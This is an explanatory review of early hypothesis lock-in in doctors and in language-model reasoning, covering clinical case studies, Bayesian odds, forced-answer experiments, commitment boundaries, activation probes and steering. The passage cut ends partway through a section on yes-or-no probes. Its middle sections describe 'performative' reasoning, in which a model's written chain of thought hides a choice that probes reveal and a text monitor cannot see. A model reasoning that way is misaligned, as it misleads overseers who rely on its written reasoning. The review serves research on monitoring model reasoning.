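# Early Hypothesis Lock-In in Language Model Reasoning and How to Detect It

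## What is early hypothesis lock-in, and how does it arise in clinicians?

Early hypothesis lock-in is an error in which a reasoner holds on to the first hypothesis it favoured more firmly than all the evidence seen so far warrants. The best-known examples come from medicine, because doctors have to form an opinion from partial information and then revise it as results arrive. Researchers now study whether language models make the same error. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and anyone who relies on that reasoning needs to know whether it can still change the answer.

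*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013), a neurologist's case analysis for a US patient-safety website, shows the error clearly. A previously healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made vasculitis their provisional diagnosis, started him on steroids and a second drug that suppresses the immune system, and sent him home once he felt better. Over the next months, repeat MRI scans showed the masses getting worse, but the doctors kept the diagnosis. Four months after his first visit, the man returned, disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

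Newman-Toker faults how the doctors handled the first diagnosis after making it, not the diagnosis itself, since vasculitis explained all the recent symptoms. The patient's improvement on steroids seemed to confirm vasculitis, but steroids also relieve symptoms in people with swollen brain tumours, so it was weak evidence of which disease he had. The scans were much stronger evidence, and they pointed away from vasculitis. Meanwhile, the doctors stopped thinking of the diagnosis as provisional, and the word disappeared from the patient's chart, although no new finding justified the change.

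### Lock-in, early commitment and rationalization

Lock-in concerns how well a reasoner's confidence matches the evidence. It is distinct from early commitment and rationalization, though they often occur together. A reasoner commits early when it settles on an answer well before its reasoning ends, whether or not the evidence justifies doing so. Written reasoning is a rationalization when it defends an answer that the writer had already chosen and that the written steps did not produce.

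A doctor who sees a band of blisters along one side of a patient's chest may settle on shingles within seconds. This early commitment is reasonable if the rash is as typical as it looks, because her confidence fits what she has seen and she would abandon the diagnosis if a laboratory test contradicted it.

Lock-in can also happen without early commitment. A clinician might call a case undecided for a week and order every test he can think of, but give slightly too little weight to each result that counts against the hypothesis he leaned towards on the first day. On the last day he settles on that hypothesis, even though the results favour another one.

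Rationalization can occur without settling on an answer early or holding on to it too firmly. Suppose a junior doctor weighs a case fairly to the end and recognizes the right diagnosis from a sense of familiarity that she cannot put into words. The hospital requires a written justification, so she writes a tidy deduction from textbook criteria, although she did not reach the diagnosis that way. The distinction is less clear in a language model, where the written text is most of the reasoning that anyone can see. A model that has its answer before it writes the first word has, by definition, committed early. Its text is also a rationalization unless writing it helped the model reach the answer.

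### The clinical vocabulary

Doctors call the list of diagnoses still under consideration the differential. Most of the named errors in this field are ways of mishandling that list. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) discusses a second case that contains several of them. A 61-year-old man told his doctor about burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor attributed it to peripheral neuropathy, which is nerve damage in the limbs. The man came back six times in two months with the same complaint and got the same explanation. An emergency department eventually found a blocked artery, and he lost the leg above the knee.

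Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before adequately checking the alternatives. In this case nobody put arterial disease on the differential, although about 15% of primary care patients with foot pain have it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits the favoured diagnosis and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. A doctor who suspects neuropathy may ask about tingling in the painful foot, but this hardly helps because a blocked artery can cause tingling too. It would be better to ask whether the other foot hurts, since neuropathy usually affects both sides. Etchells cites an experiment in which only 17% of medical students looked for information that could distinguish between the main possible diagnoses. The rest mostly collected findings that fitted their first impression.

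Anchoring occurs when the first value, cue or hypothesis that a reasoner meets influences a later judgment. Medical writers often use the word for the whole failure to revise, as Etchells does for the six return visits. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because an anchor can influence a judgment even when it is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, 191 Iowa physicians estimated the chance that hypothetical patients had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The average estimate was 23% among those who had first met an irrelevant low number and 53% among those who had met a high one. The two groups' treatment choices did not differ, however, so an anchor can change an estimate without changing the decision.

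Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that researchers who run experiments with written cases regularly confuse anchoring with confirmation bias, because both end with a doctor who sticks to a first impression. On their account, anchoring distorts how much weight doctors give the first cue, while confirmation bias distorts how they search for evidence and then interpret it. In one study they discuss, doctors tended to adopt a diagnosis that the patient suggested. The experimenters never recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the suggestion shifted an existing judgment or gave them a hypothesis that they then set out to confirm. Martínez and Martínez add that an anchor can be helpful, since a doctor who starts from the true frequency of a disease will usually estimate better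 than one who ignores it.

### The vocabulary for language models

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Each new piece of text depends on everything before it, so the written steps can influence the answer, though they don't necessarily do so.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Often the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A chain of thought that justifies a lucky guess then gets the same score as one that weighs the alternatives fairly.

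Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They can carry information the model has not yet written, including information about its final answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read this information from the activations. If a probe can predict the final answer from the activations at the first line of a chain of thought, that is a sign of early commitment, though it does not prove that the model uses the information the probe picked up. Researchers who study doctors have no comparable tool and must rely on what doctors say and do.

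### How soon doctors form hypotheses

Systematic observation of doctors at work began in the early 1970s with Arthur Elstein's group at Michigan State University and another at McMaster University in Canada. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how both groups had experienced clinicians and students examine standardized patients, who all present the same scripted complaint. The participants at Michigan State thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a recording afterwards and explained what they had been thinking. Both groups of researchers found that the clinicians formed several diagnostic hypotheses within a few minutes and spent the rest of the encounter gathering data to rule them in or out. Elstein called this the hypothetico-deductive method.

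Physicians outside the teaching hospital showed the same pattern. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) sent simulated patients to 18 family physicians and 19 general internists and analysed 62 encounters. These physicians also developed multiple hypotheses early and used them to guide their questions. Few completed a routine inquiry before diagnosing. In later work, emergency physicians talked through footage from head-mounted cameras. They formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient and three quarters in the first five minutes of the encounter.

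Good doctors form hypotheses no later than poor ones, so early hypotheses are not themselves the problem. Students in the early studies worked in the same way as experts, and Norman reports that the experts' hypotheses were better, but not more numerous or quicker. The accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. In another study, primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases. A doctor who keeps her first hypothesis has therefore usually been right from the start, so counting how often doctors keep their first hypothesis will not measure lock-in.

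But a hypothesis that guides the doctor's questions also determines which evidence the doctor will see. A doctor can keep a poor hypothesis because nobody asked the question that would have ruled it out, as in the case of the painful foot.

### How often first impressions do harm

The most cited count comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which examined 100 diagnostic errors involving internists. The errors were found through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety had caused injury, including 33 deaths. Reviewers used the records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors to identify everything that contributed to each error. Cognitive factors played a part in 74% of the cases. These rarely included a lack of knowledge and were mostly failures to put information together properly, with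 premature closure the most common.

These numbers cover only errors that somebody had already found. They don't measure how often doctors close early and turn out to be right, which must be very often, given the evidence about chief complaints. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, so some of the premature closure in retrospective reviews is probably hindsight. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues in which agreement about which biases a case contained was close to zero, even among experts on diagnostic error. The experts found twice as many biases in an otherwise identical case when the write-up revealed that the doctor's diagnosis had been wrong.

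Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, avoided that problem by looking at what doctors did across a whole hospital system, whether or not anything went wrong. They used 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with congestive heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, which needs different treatment. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit. That note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of visits, although every patient had it.

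Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for age, risk factors for clots, the severity of the heart failure and other factors. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits, against 13.4% otherwise, and when they did test, they did so 15.5 minutes later. They also ordered the blood test for assessing heart failure more often, in 78.0% of visits against 71.1%. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed an embolism in 1.2% of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure and 1.1% of the others. The mention of heart failure therefore seems to have led doctors to test less for embolism, even though there was no lower risk to justify it.

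Ly and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a study in which the notes were not assigned at random. A nurse may have known things about a patient that the records do not show, or the patient may have told both nurse and doctor that it was the heart again. The sample is also smaller than the total suggests, because only about 4,400 visits had the note. The confidence interval is compatible with a true embolism rate about a fifth lower in that group, which would explain some but not all of the roughly one-third drop in testing. The study also reports that doctors found fewer embolisms during the emergency visit itself when the note was present, but the unadjusted figure for that group rests on roughly two patients.

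The study measured how much less doctors searched for an alternative diagnosis after somebody else supplied a cue. It does not show doctors keeping their own diagnosis despite a contrary result, so it is better evidence for anchoring and premature closure than for lock-in in the full sense. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful.

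### Bias or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why doctors fail to revise a wrong diagnosis. Newman-Toker traces many diagnostic errors to cognitive biases, with premature closure among the most common. Martínez and Martínez also hold that these biases cause more failures than gaps in knowledge do. If they are right, the remedy is to teach doctors to notice a bias and slow down. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, instead give knowledge the central role. On that view, a doctor sticks with the wrong diagnosis mainly because she does not know enough about the right one to see that it fits better.

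Experiments on slowing down favour the knowledge explanation. In three studies, some doctors were told to be careful and thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and accuracy did not differ, although severe time pressure did make novices less accurate in another experiment. Staal, Alsma and colleagues, who tested 117 residents (doctors in specialist training), also start from the premise that slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate. In a further study, residents could go back over cases they had diagnosed quickly. They had made errors in half of the cases, and changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those.

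Training doctors to recognize biases has done no better. Where researchers measured errors after courses that taught the names of the biases, they found no reduction. In one comparison, a checklist of general questions about one's own thinking brought no significant benefit, while a checklist of 25 possible diagnoses for the case at hand improved accuracy. Doctors also do somewhat better when they go back to a case and write down the findings that do not fit their working diagnosis. That exercise targets lock-in directly, but it only works for people who know enough to recognize those findings.

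*Context and clinical reasoning* (McBee, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2018), a small study of medical students, shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Seventeen students watched recorded consultations and thought aloud. One patient with HIV had a new mark on her leg from Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that should have made the students suspect HIV. Some students discounted the mark and kept their diagnosis of strep throat, which looks like lock-in. But one student thought the mark was a bruise, so he did not know there was contrary evidence to resist. McBee and colleagues had not seen this kind of anchoring in earlier studies of residents and qualified physicians, which also suggests that knowledge protects against it.

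In the most useful experiment, researchers tested 68 residents in two Dutch hospitals on the findings that distinguish six diseases from similar ones. A week later, the residents diagnosed cases of those diseases, some of which had a striking but misleading feature near the start. Residents who knew more were misled less often by this feature, but did no better on cases without it. The two groups spent equally long on the misleading cases and were equally confident about them, so extra deliberation does not explain the difference.

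This narrows the dispute considerably. Lack of knowledge alone did not cause the additional errors, since the less knowledgeable residents did well until an early cue misled them. Residents with more knowledge were better able to resist the cue. The same ambiguity will arise when a language model ignores a contrary finding, because it may be locked in or may lack the relevant knowledge. Before calling this lock-in, researchers need to check whether the model can interpret the finding correctly when it has not already favoured a hypothesis.

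### How much confidence does the evidence warrant?

Calling a reasoner too confident requires a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use in the form of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are its probability divided by the other's, so a probability of 0.75 against 0.25 makes odds of 3 to 1. Each new finding has a likelihood ratio: how probable the finding is if the first hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the second is true. The rule is then a single multiplication:

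odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

In the vasculitis case, feeling better on steroids is likely under either diagnosis, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely have changed the odds. Masses that grow during treatment are more likely with a tumour, so every scan that showed growth should have lowered the odds of vasculitis. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (2011) describes anchoring as a departure from this rule, in which the final probability stays too close to its starting value.

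An invented example shows what the departure looks like in numbers. Two hypotheses, H1 and H2, start at even odds. One finding favours H1 by 3 to 1 and another favours H2 by 6 to 1. If the H1 finding comes first, the odds on H1 go to 3 and then, divided by 6, to one half. If it comes second, they go to one sixth and then, multiplied by 3, to one half again. Odds of one half are a probability of 0.33, and H1 ends there in either order. (Simple multiplication assumes that neither finding affects how likely the other is once the true hypothesis is given. Where that fails, the second likelihood ratio has to take the first finding into account, and the order still makes no difference.)

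A second reasoner counts evidence against the current favourite at the square root of its strength, and all other evidence at full strength. If the H1 finding comes first, H1 becomes the favourite at 3 to 1. The H2 finding should then divide those odds by 6, but this reasoner divides them by only 2.45, so H1 ends at a probability of 0.55. If the H2 finding comes first, H2 becomes the favourite at 6 to 1, the H1 finding counts as 1.73 instead of 3, and H1 ends at 0.22. A third reasoner, for comparison, counts every finding at the square root of its strength, whichever hypothesis it favours.

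| How the reasoner weighs evidence | Final probability of H1, H1 finding first | Final probability of H1, H2 finding first |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Discounts evidence against its favourite | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Discounts all evidence equally | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The reasoner in the last row is too cautious, but it does not favour its first idea, and the order of the findings does not affect it. Only the reasoner that protects its favourite ends with different probabilities when the order changes. It backs the wrong hypothesis in one order and the right one in the other, but it is locked in even when it is right, at 0.78 where 0.67 is warranted. A test that checks only whether the final answer is correct would miss that second case. The direction of an order effect matters too, because a reasoner that gives too much weight to the latest finding will also be affected by order,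 and its fault is close to the opposite of lock-in.

By this standard, early confidence on an easy question is not a fault. Suppose the first finding favours H1 by 99 to 1, so that a probability of 0.99 is correct. If a later finding favours H2 by 2 to 1, the probability of H1 should fall only to 0.98, so a reasoner should barely change its confidence. The signs of lock-in are that confidence falls by less than the contrary evidence requires, and that the hypothesis that got ahead first keeps an advantage it would not have had if the same findings had come in the reverse order.

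## At what point in its reasoning does a model settle on an answer?

Researchers can stop a language model partway through its reasoning, ask for its answer, and then ask again one sentence later without the first interruption affecting the second answer. Several groups used this method in 2026 to find out when models settle on an answer. Some found models that settle before they have written a quarter of their reasoning, while another found models that almost never have the right answer after the first step. The groups studied different questions, models and chains of thought, which explains most of the disagreement.

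### Forced answering

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when researchers cut its chain of thought short and make it answer at once. Lanham and colleagues used the technique in 2023 to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. The usual procedure is:

1. Let the model write its full chain of thought and final answer.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. Give the model the question and the first few sentences, followed by the marker that ends its reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
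4. Record the answer the model fills in and the probability it assigns to that answer.
5. Check whether this answer matches the one the model gave after the full chain.

Researchers repeat the last three steps for every possible cut, from no sentences to the whole chain. The results, in order, form the chain's confidence trajectory. Since the comparison is with the model's own final answer, the trajectory shows when the model settled, whether or not that answer was right.

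However, interrupting the reasoning can distort the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on addition. On 100 problems with two or four digits, two versions got 98% and 99% right without reasoning, only about 20% when they had to answer two thirds of the way through a chain of thought, and between 89% and 96% with the whole chain. The score probably drops midway because, when a chain breaks off in the middle of a column sum, the model is most likely to write a partial result next.

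Dalton therefore distinguishes whether the right answer is available at a given point from whether the answer stays right at every later point. In these chains, the right answer was often available at the start but became stable only near the end. A wrong answer forced mid-chain is therefore weak evidence that the model is undecided. A confident forced answer that matches the final one is better evidence of commitment, especially if every later cut gives the same result.

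### The commitment boundary

The most detailed measurements of timing come from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4. The tasks were competition mathematics (a standard set and a harder one), logic puzzles, and graduate-level science questions.

Write p_i for the model's confidence after i sentences, measured as the probability of the first token of its answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The commitment boundary, i*, is the sentence at which confidence rises most:

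Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

i* = the i with the largest Δ_i

Suppose confidence starts at 0.20 in a ten-sentence chain, is 0.24 after the third sentence, jumps to 0.86 after the fourth, and ends at 0.92. The largest rise from one sentence to the next is 0.62, so the boundary is the fourth sentence, 40% of the way through.

Any rising series has a largest step, so the formula would produce a boundary even for a chain whose confidence climbed evenly. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, however, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a real jump. At most points, the model's confidence was close to either its starting level or its final level.

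Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task. For gpt-oss-20b, the range was 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the model than on the task. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Sentences opening with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so such words alone do not show that a model has yet to settle on an answer.

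Models often tried out other answers before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues called an answer a mid-guess if it differed from the final answer and the model's confidence in it was above a threshold, set halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning and its confidence at the end. On the standard mathematics set, many of gpt-oss-20b's chains went straight to the final answer, but a good share contained at least one mid-guess, to which the model gave an average probability of 0.69. Chains with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem several times, it mostly produced the same mid-guesses.

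This is some evidence against lock-in, because a locked-in model would have trouble dropping an answer it held at 0.69. But some mid-guesses may be partial results that the model gave only because it was interrupted, as in Dalton's additions. For instance, Gemma 4 was working towards 70 by computing 21 + 56 − 7, and interrupting it at the wrong moment gives 21 as its answer.

### Testing whether the later text matters

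Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in the reasoning to see which part of the chain the answer depended on. They tested only gpt-oss-20b on the harder mathematics problems, shifting a random share of the numbers up or down by one to five. In one condition they kept the full chain and changed numbers only after the boundary, and in the other they cut the chain at the boundary and changed numbers in what remained.

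| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived, changes after the boundary | Answer survived, changes before the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The comparison is uneven. Changes after the boundary left all the earlier reasoning intact, which was enough to produce the answer, but changes before it left the model no later text in which to correct the errors. A fairer test would change the early numbers and keep the rest of the chain. The later text also has some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs in the table.

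The timing figures have a different weakness because they cover only a selected set of chains. Scalena and colleagues left out every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and required the reasoning to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. These rules suit a study of how reasoning helps, but they exclude questions the model gets right from the outset, so the figures probably understate how often models commit early. The rules probably also remove nearly all chains that end in a wrong answer, where lock-in would do the most harm.

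### Comparing internal confidence with the written text

A model that settles on an answer early may say so or may go on writing as if it were undecided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) aimed to distinguish these cases in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions with four options. At each point in a chain of reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer with a probe on its activations, by forcing it to answer at that point, and with a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and either named the option the reasoning was heading for or replied that it could not tell.

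The probe had to combine activations from the whole chain up to that point. On R1 it predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions, while a simpler probe that read one token at a time reached 32%, not far above chance. When Boppana and colleagues trained the better probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%. This suggests that it had been reading information already in the activations rather than computing the answers itself.

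They call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer reveals a choice that the monitor cannot yet find in the text. Performative reasoning overlaps with rationalization but differs from it, because text is performative only if it hides how confident the model is.

The result depended heavily on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarized this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise along the chain. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was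 much smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

A near-zero difference in slopes means that the gap between probe and monitor stays about the same, not that there is no gap. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was still somewhat ahead. The monitor's instructions to withhold a prediction when uncertain must have widened the gap, but they were the same for both sets of questions, so they alone are unlikely to explain the contrast between the two sets.

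Two of R1's chains illustrate these results. One question asked what the term "New World Order" had meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The model at first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. But at step 38 the model considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

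Model size also seemed to matter. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the full R1 was accurate almost from the beginning of the reasoning. For versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy stayed flat until late in the reasoning, then rose. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion, it started near chance and rose mainly in the second half. A larger model can probably answer more of the questions without reasoning through them. But factors other than size could also explain the differences, because the smaller models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs, and some of their probes may have trained badly.

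### Does backtracking reflect a real change of mind?

Phrases like "wait, that's wrong" would be for show if models wrote them just as often when already certain of their answer. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then separated out the chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux. The monitor marked 2.0% of steps in these chains and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

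Boppana and colleagues' counts show that these turns are about twice as common when the model is less certain, which is weaker than their claim that the turns appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. They also could not reliably match a particular turn to a particular shift. In R1's chains on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, the written turn sometimes seemed to come before the shift, and the pattern changed when the researchers varied how many steps they looked at. Backtracking is therefore a rough sign that a chain involves real uncertainty, but it does not show when the model's confidence shifted.

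### Stopping early

If later reasoning rarely changes the answer, stopping early should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens.

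Scalena and colleagues similarly used a probe trained to recognize when a model had reached its final answer. On the standard mathematics set, stopping gpt-oss-20b the first time the probe detected a final answer kept 89% of the model's accuracy and used 39% fewer tokens. Waiting for five detections in a row kept 98% of its accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens. The extra text therefore corrected some answers, and researchers studying lock-in would want to know which ones.

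### A study in which answers arrive late

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that models almost never settled on an answer early. The study tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which follow instructions but are not reasoning models, on 200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Garcia let each model write its solution, then cut the solution off after each step and asked the model for the answer.

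| Model | No reasoning | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 49% |

The 3B model could correctly answer 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right after writing only the first step, and the 7B model could answer 4.1%. Each percentage represents about four problems, but the upper ends of the confidence intervals are only 9% and 10%. Garcia concludes that these models work out the answer as they write.

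The figures cover only correct answers, so they exclude cases where a model settled on a wrong number after the first step and kept it to the end. They show that the right answer was rarely available early, but the models may still have often committed early to wrong ones.

Garcia mainly examines a flaw in tests that corrupt part of a finished chain to see which steps matter. Many such chains end with a line stating the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of these chains, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. In another experiment, the reasoning was correct but the last line gave a wrong number. The 3B model repeated the wrong number in 63% of trials, the 7B model in all of them, and a 32B model in only 1%.

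Smaller models, at least, often copy an answer that is already in the text. This makes late forced answers harder to interpret, because they may only repeat what the model has just written and reveal little about what it has worked out. Copying may also explain part of the number-changing result for gpt-oss-20b. If the text after the boundary restates the answer, changing that number gives the model a wrong answer to copy.

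### Why the results differ

When a model settles on an answer depends most on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b answer after every sentence of their reasoning, and kept the questions that the models could answer without reasoning. The forced answer never changed in 87% to 99% of cases where the models had to choose a software tool from a list, compared with 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions and only 8% to 31% of mathematics problems with a numerical answer. The paper's headline figure, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on 32% of questions, is an average over these different tasks.

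The loss of accuracy from skipping the reasoning follows the same pattern. When Qwen3-4B answered almost at once, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 on numerical problems. Garcia's word problems are also numerical. They take several calculations and offer no answer choices, and the models could solve almost none of them without writing out their reasoning.

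When a model settles on an answer also depends on the model, as the contrast between Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b shows. Datta and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b kept its first answer less often than the Qwen3 models on numerical problems, but not when choosing search terms.

Finally, the studies include different reasoning chains and define settling differently. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), for example, looked only at image questions that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already in first place by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there.

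| Study | Sign that the model has settled | Chains that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest single rise in confidence | Those where reasoning clearly helped | 13–23% of the way through (Gemma 4), 43–68% (gpt-oss-20b) |
| Datta and colleagues | Forced answer stops changing | Right and wrong answers | Never changes on 50–68% of multiple-choice and 8–31% of numerical questions |
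| Garcia | Right answer available after step 1 | Those that end correctly | 3.5% and 4.1% of chains |
| *The Image Still Has a Say* | Wrong answer stays in first place | Those that end wrongly | By the midpoint in 33.8% of chains |

The result also depends on whether brief changes of answer are counted. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed an average of 3.6 times per chain, but only 0.6 times when Datta and colleagues ignored changes that did not last.

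Averaging across chains can also hide sudden jumps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that the probability of the final answer kept rising towards the end of the chain in nearly all the models tested, and takes this as a sign that they were using their reasoning. But if one chain jumps at 20% of its length, another at 50% and a third at 80%, their average rises steadily. The result is therefore compatible with the abrupt boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found in single chains.

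### Why early commitment is not enough to show lock-in

None of these studies compares a model's confidence with what the evidence warrants. In most of them, the model has all the evidence before it starts reasoning. A model that recognizes the answer to a factual question ought to settle at once, like the doctor who recognizes shingles. R1's long deliberation over "New World Order" may have wasted tokens and misled a reader about its confidence, but it was not an error of judgment if the first answer was sound.

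Late commitment does not rule out lock-in either, as with the clinician who called a case undecided for a week. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a pattern worth checking for lock-in. When a forecasting model had to answer without reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. Reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the candidate already in the lead, and on familiar kinds of questions it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Whether that concentration was justified may depend on how often the leading candidate was right.

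Early commitment to a wrong answer comes closest to lock-in, but some definitions of commitment exclude it. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first cut that yields the correct answer, so a chain that never reaches the correct answer counts as uncommitted, even if the model was sure of a wrong one. Datta and colleagues' results suggest that such chains can be common. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the forced answer never changed in 39% of chains, but the model got only 5% of the questions right. It therefore began with a wrong answer and kept it on at least a third of the questions, though it may simply not have known the right one.

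## Is the answer already decided before the reasoning begins?

A language model has processed the whole question before it writes the first word of its reasoning, so researchers can look for the final answer in its activations at that point. In 2026, several groups found signs of the answer there, mostly on simple questions with two possible answers. Two groups could also change the answer by altering the activations. However, their changes were much larger than the usual difference between the activations for one answer and the other, so the experiments don't show that models normally decide first and reason afterwards.

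### How a probe reads an early answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models that follow instructions but are not reasoning models, and trained a probe for each model and task:

1. Let the model reason about 500 questions and record its final answers.
2. For each question, save the activations at the last token before the reasoning, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:".
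3. Average the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and do the same for "no".
4. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w.
5. Score 500 new questions by how closely their activations point along w.

w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

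The probe's training labels are the model's own answers, whether or not they are correct. On one task, spotting anachronisms, the models answered between 67% and 88% of questions correctly, but the probes predicted the models' answers with an AUC of at least 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have been wrong wherever the model was wrong, so it could not have scored that high.

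### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), two models missed almost every collapsed lung in a set of chest X-rays, yet probes on their activations detected the condition with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The activations therefore contained some information about the collapsed lungs that the models' answers did not reflect.

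A probe may also detect something other than what its designers intended. In another set of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat it. When the researchers left out the patients with drains, the AUC for one model fell from 0.786 to 0.598, so the probe had partly been detecting the treatment.

Steering tests whether the information can affect the answer. Researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations and let the model continue:

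new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". When α is 1, the push equals the average difference between the two groups of questions. Researchers need a control, usually an equally large push in an unrelated direction, because any strong disturbance can make a model guess. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will change its answer about half the time.

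### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The four tasks were spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and checking a conclusion about the order of three objects.

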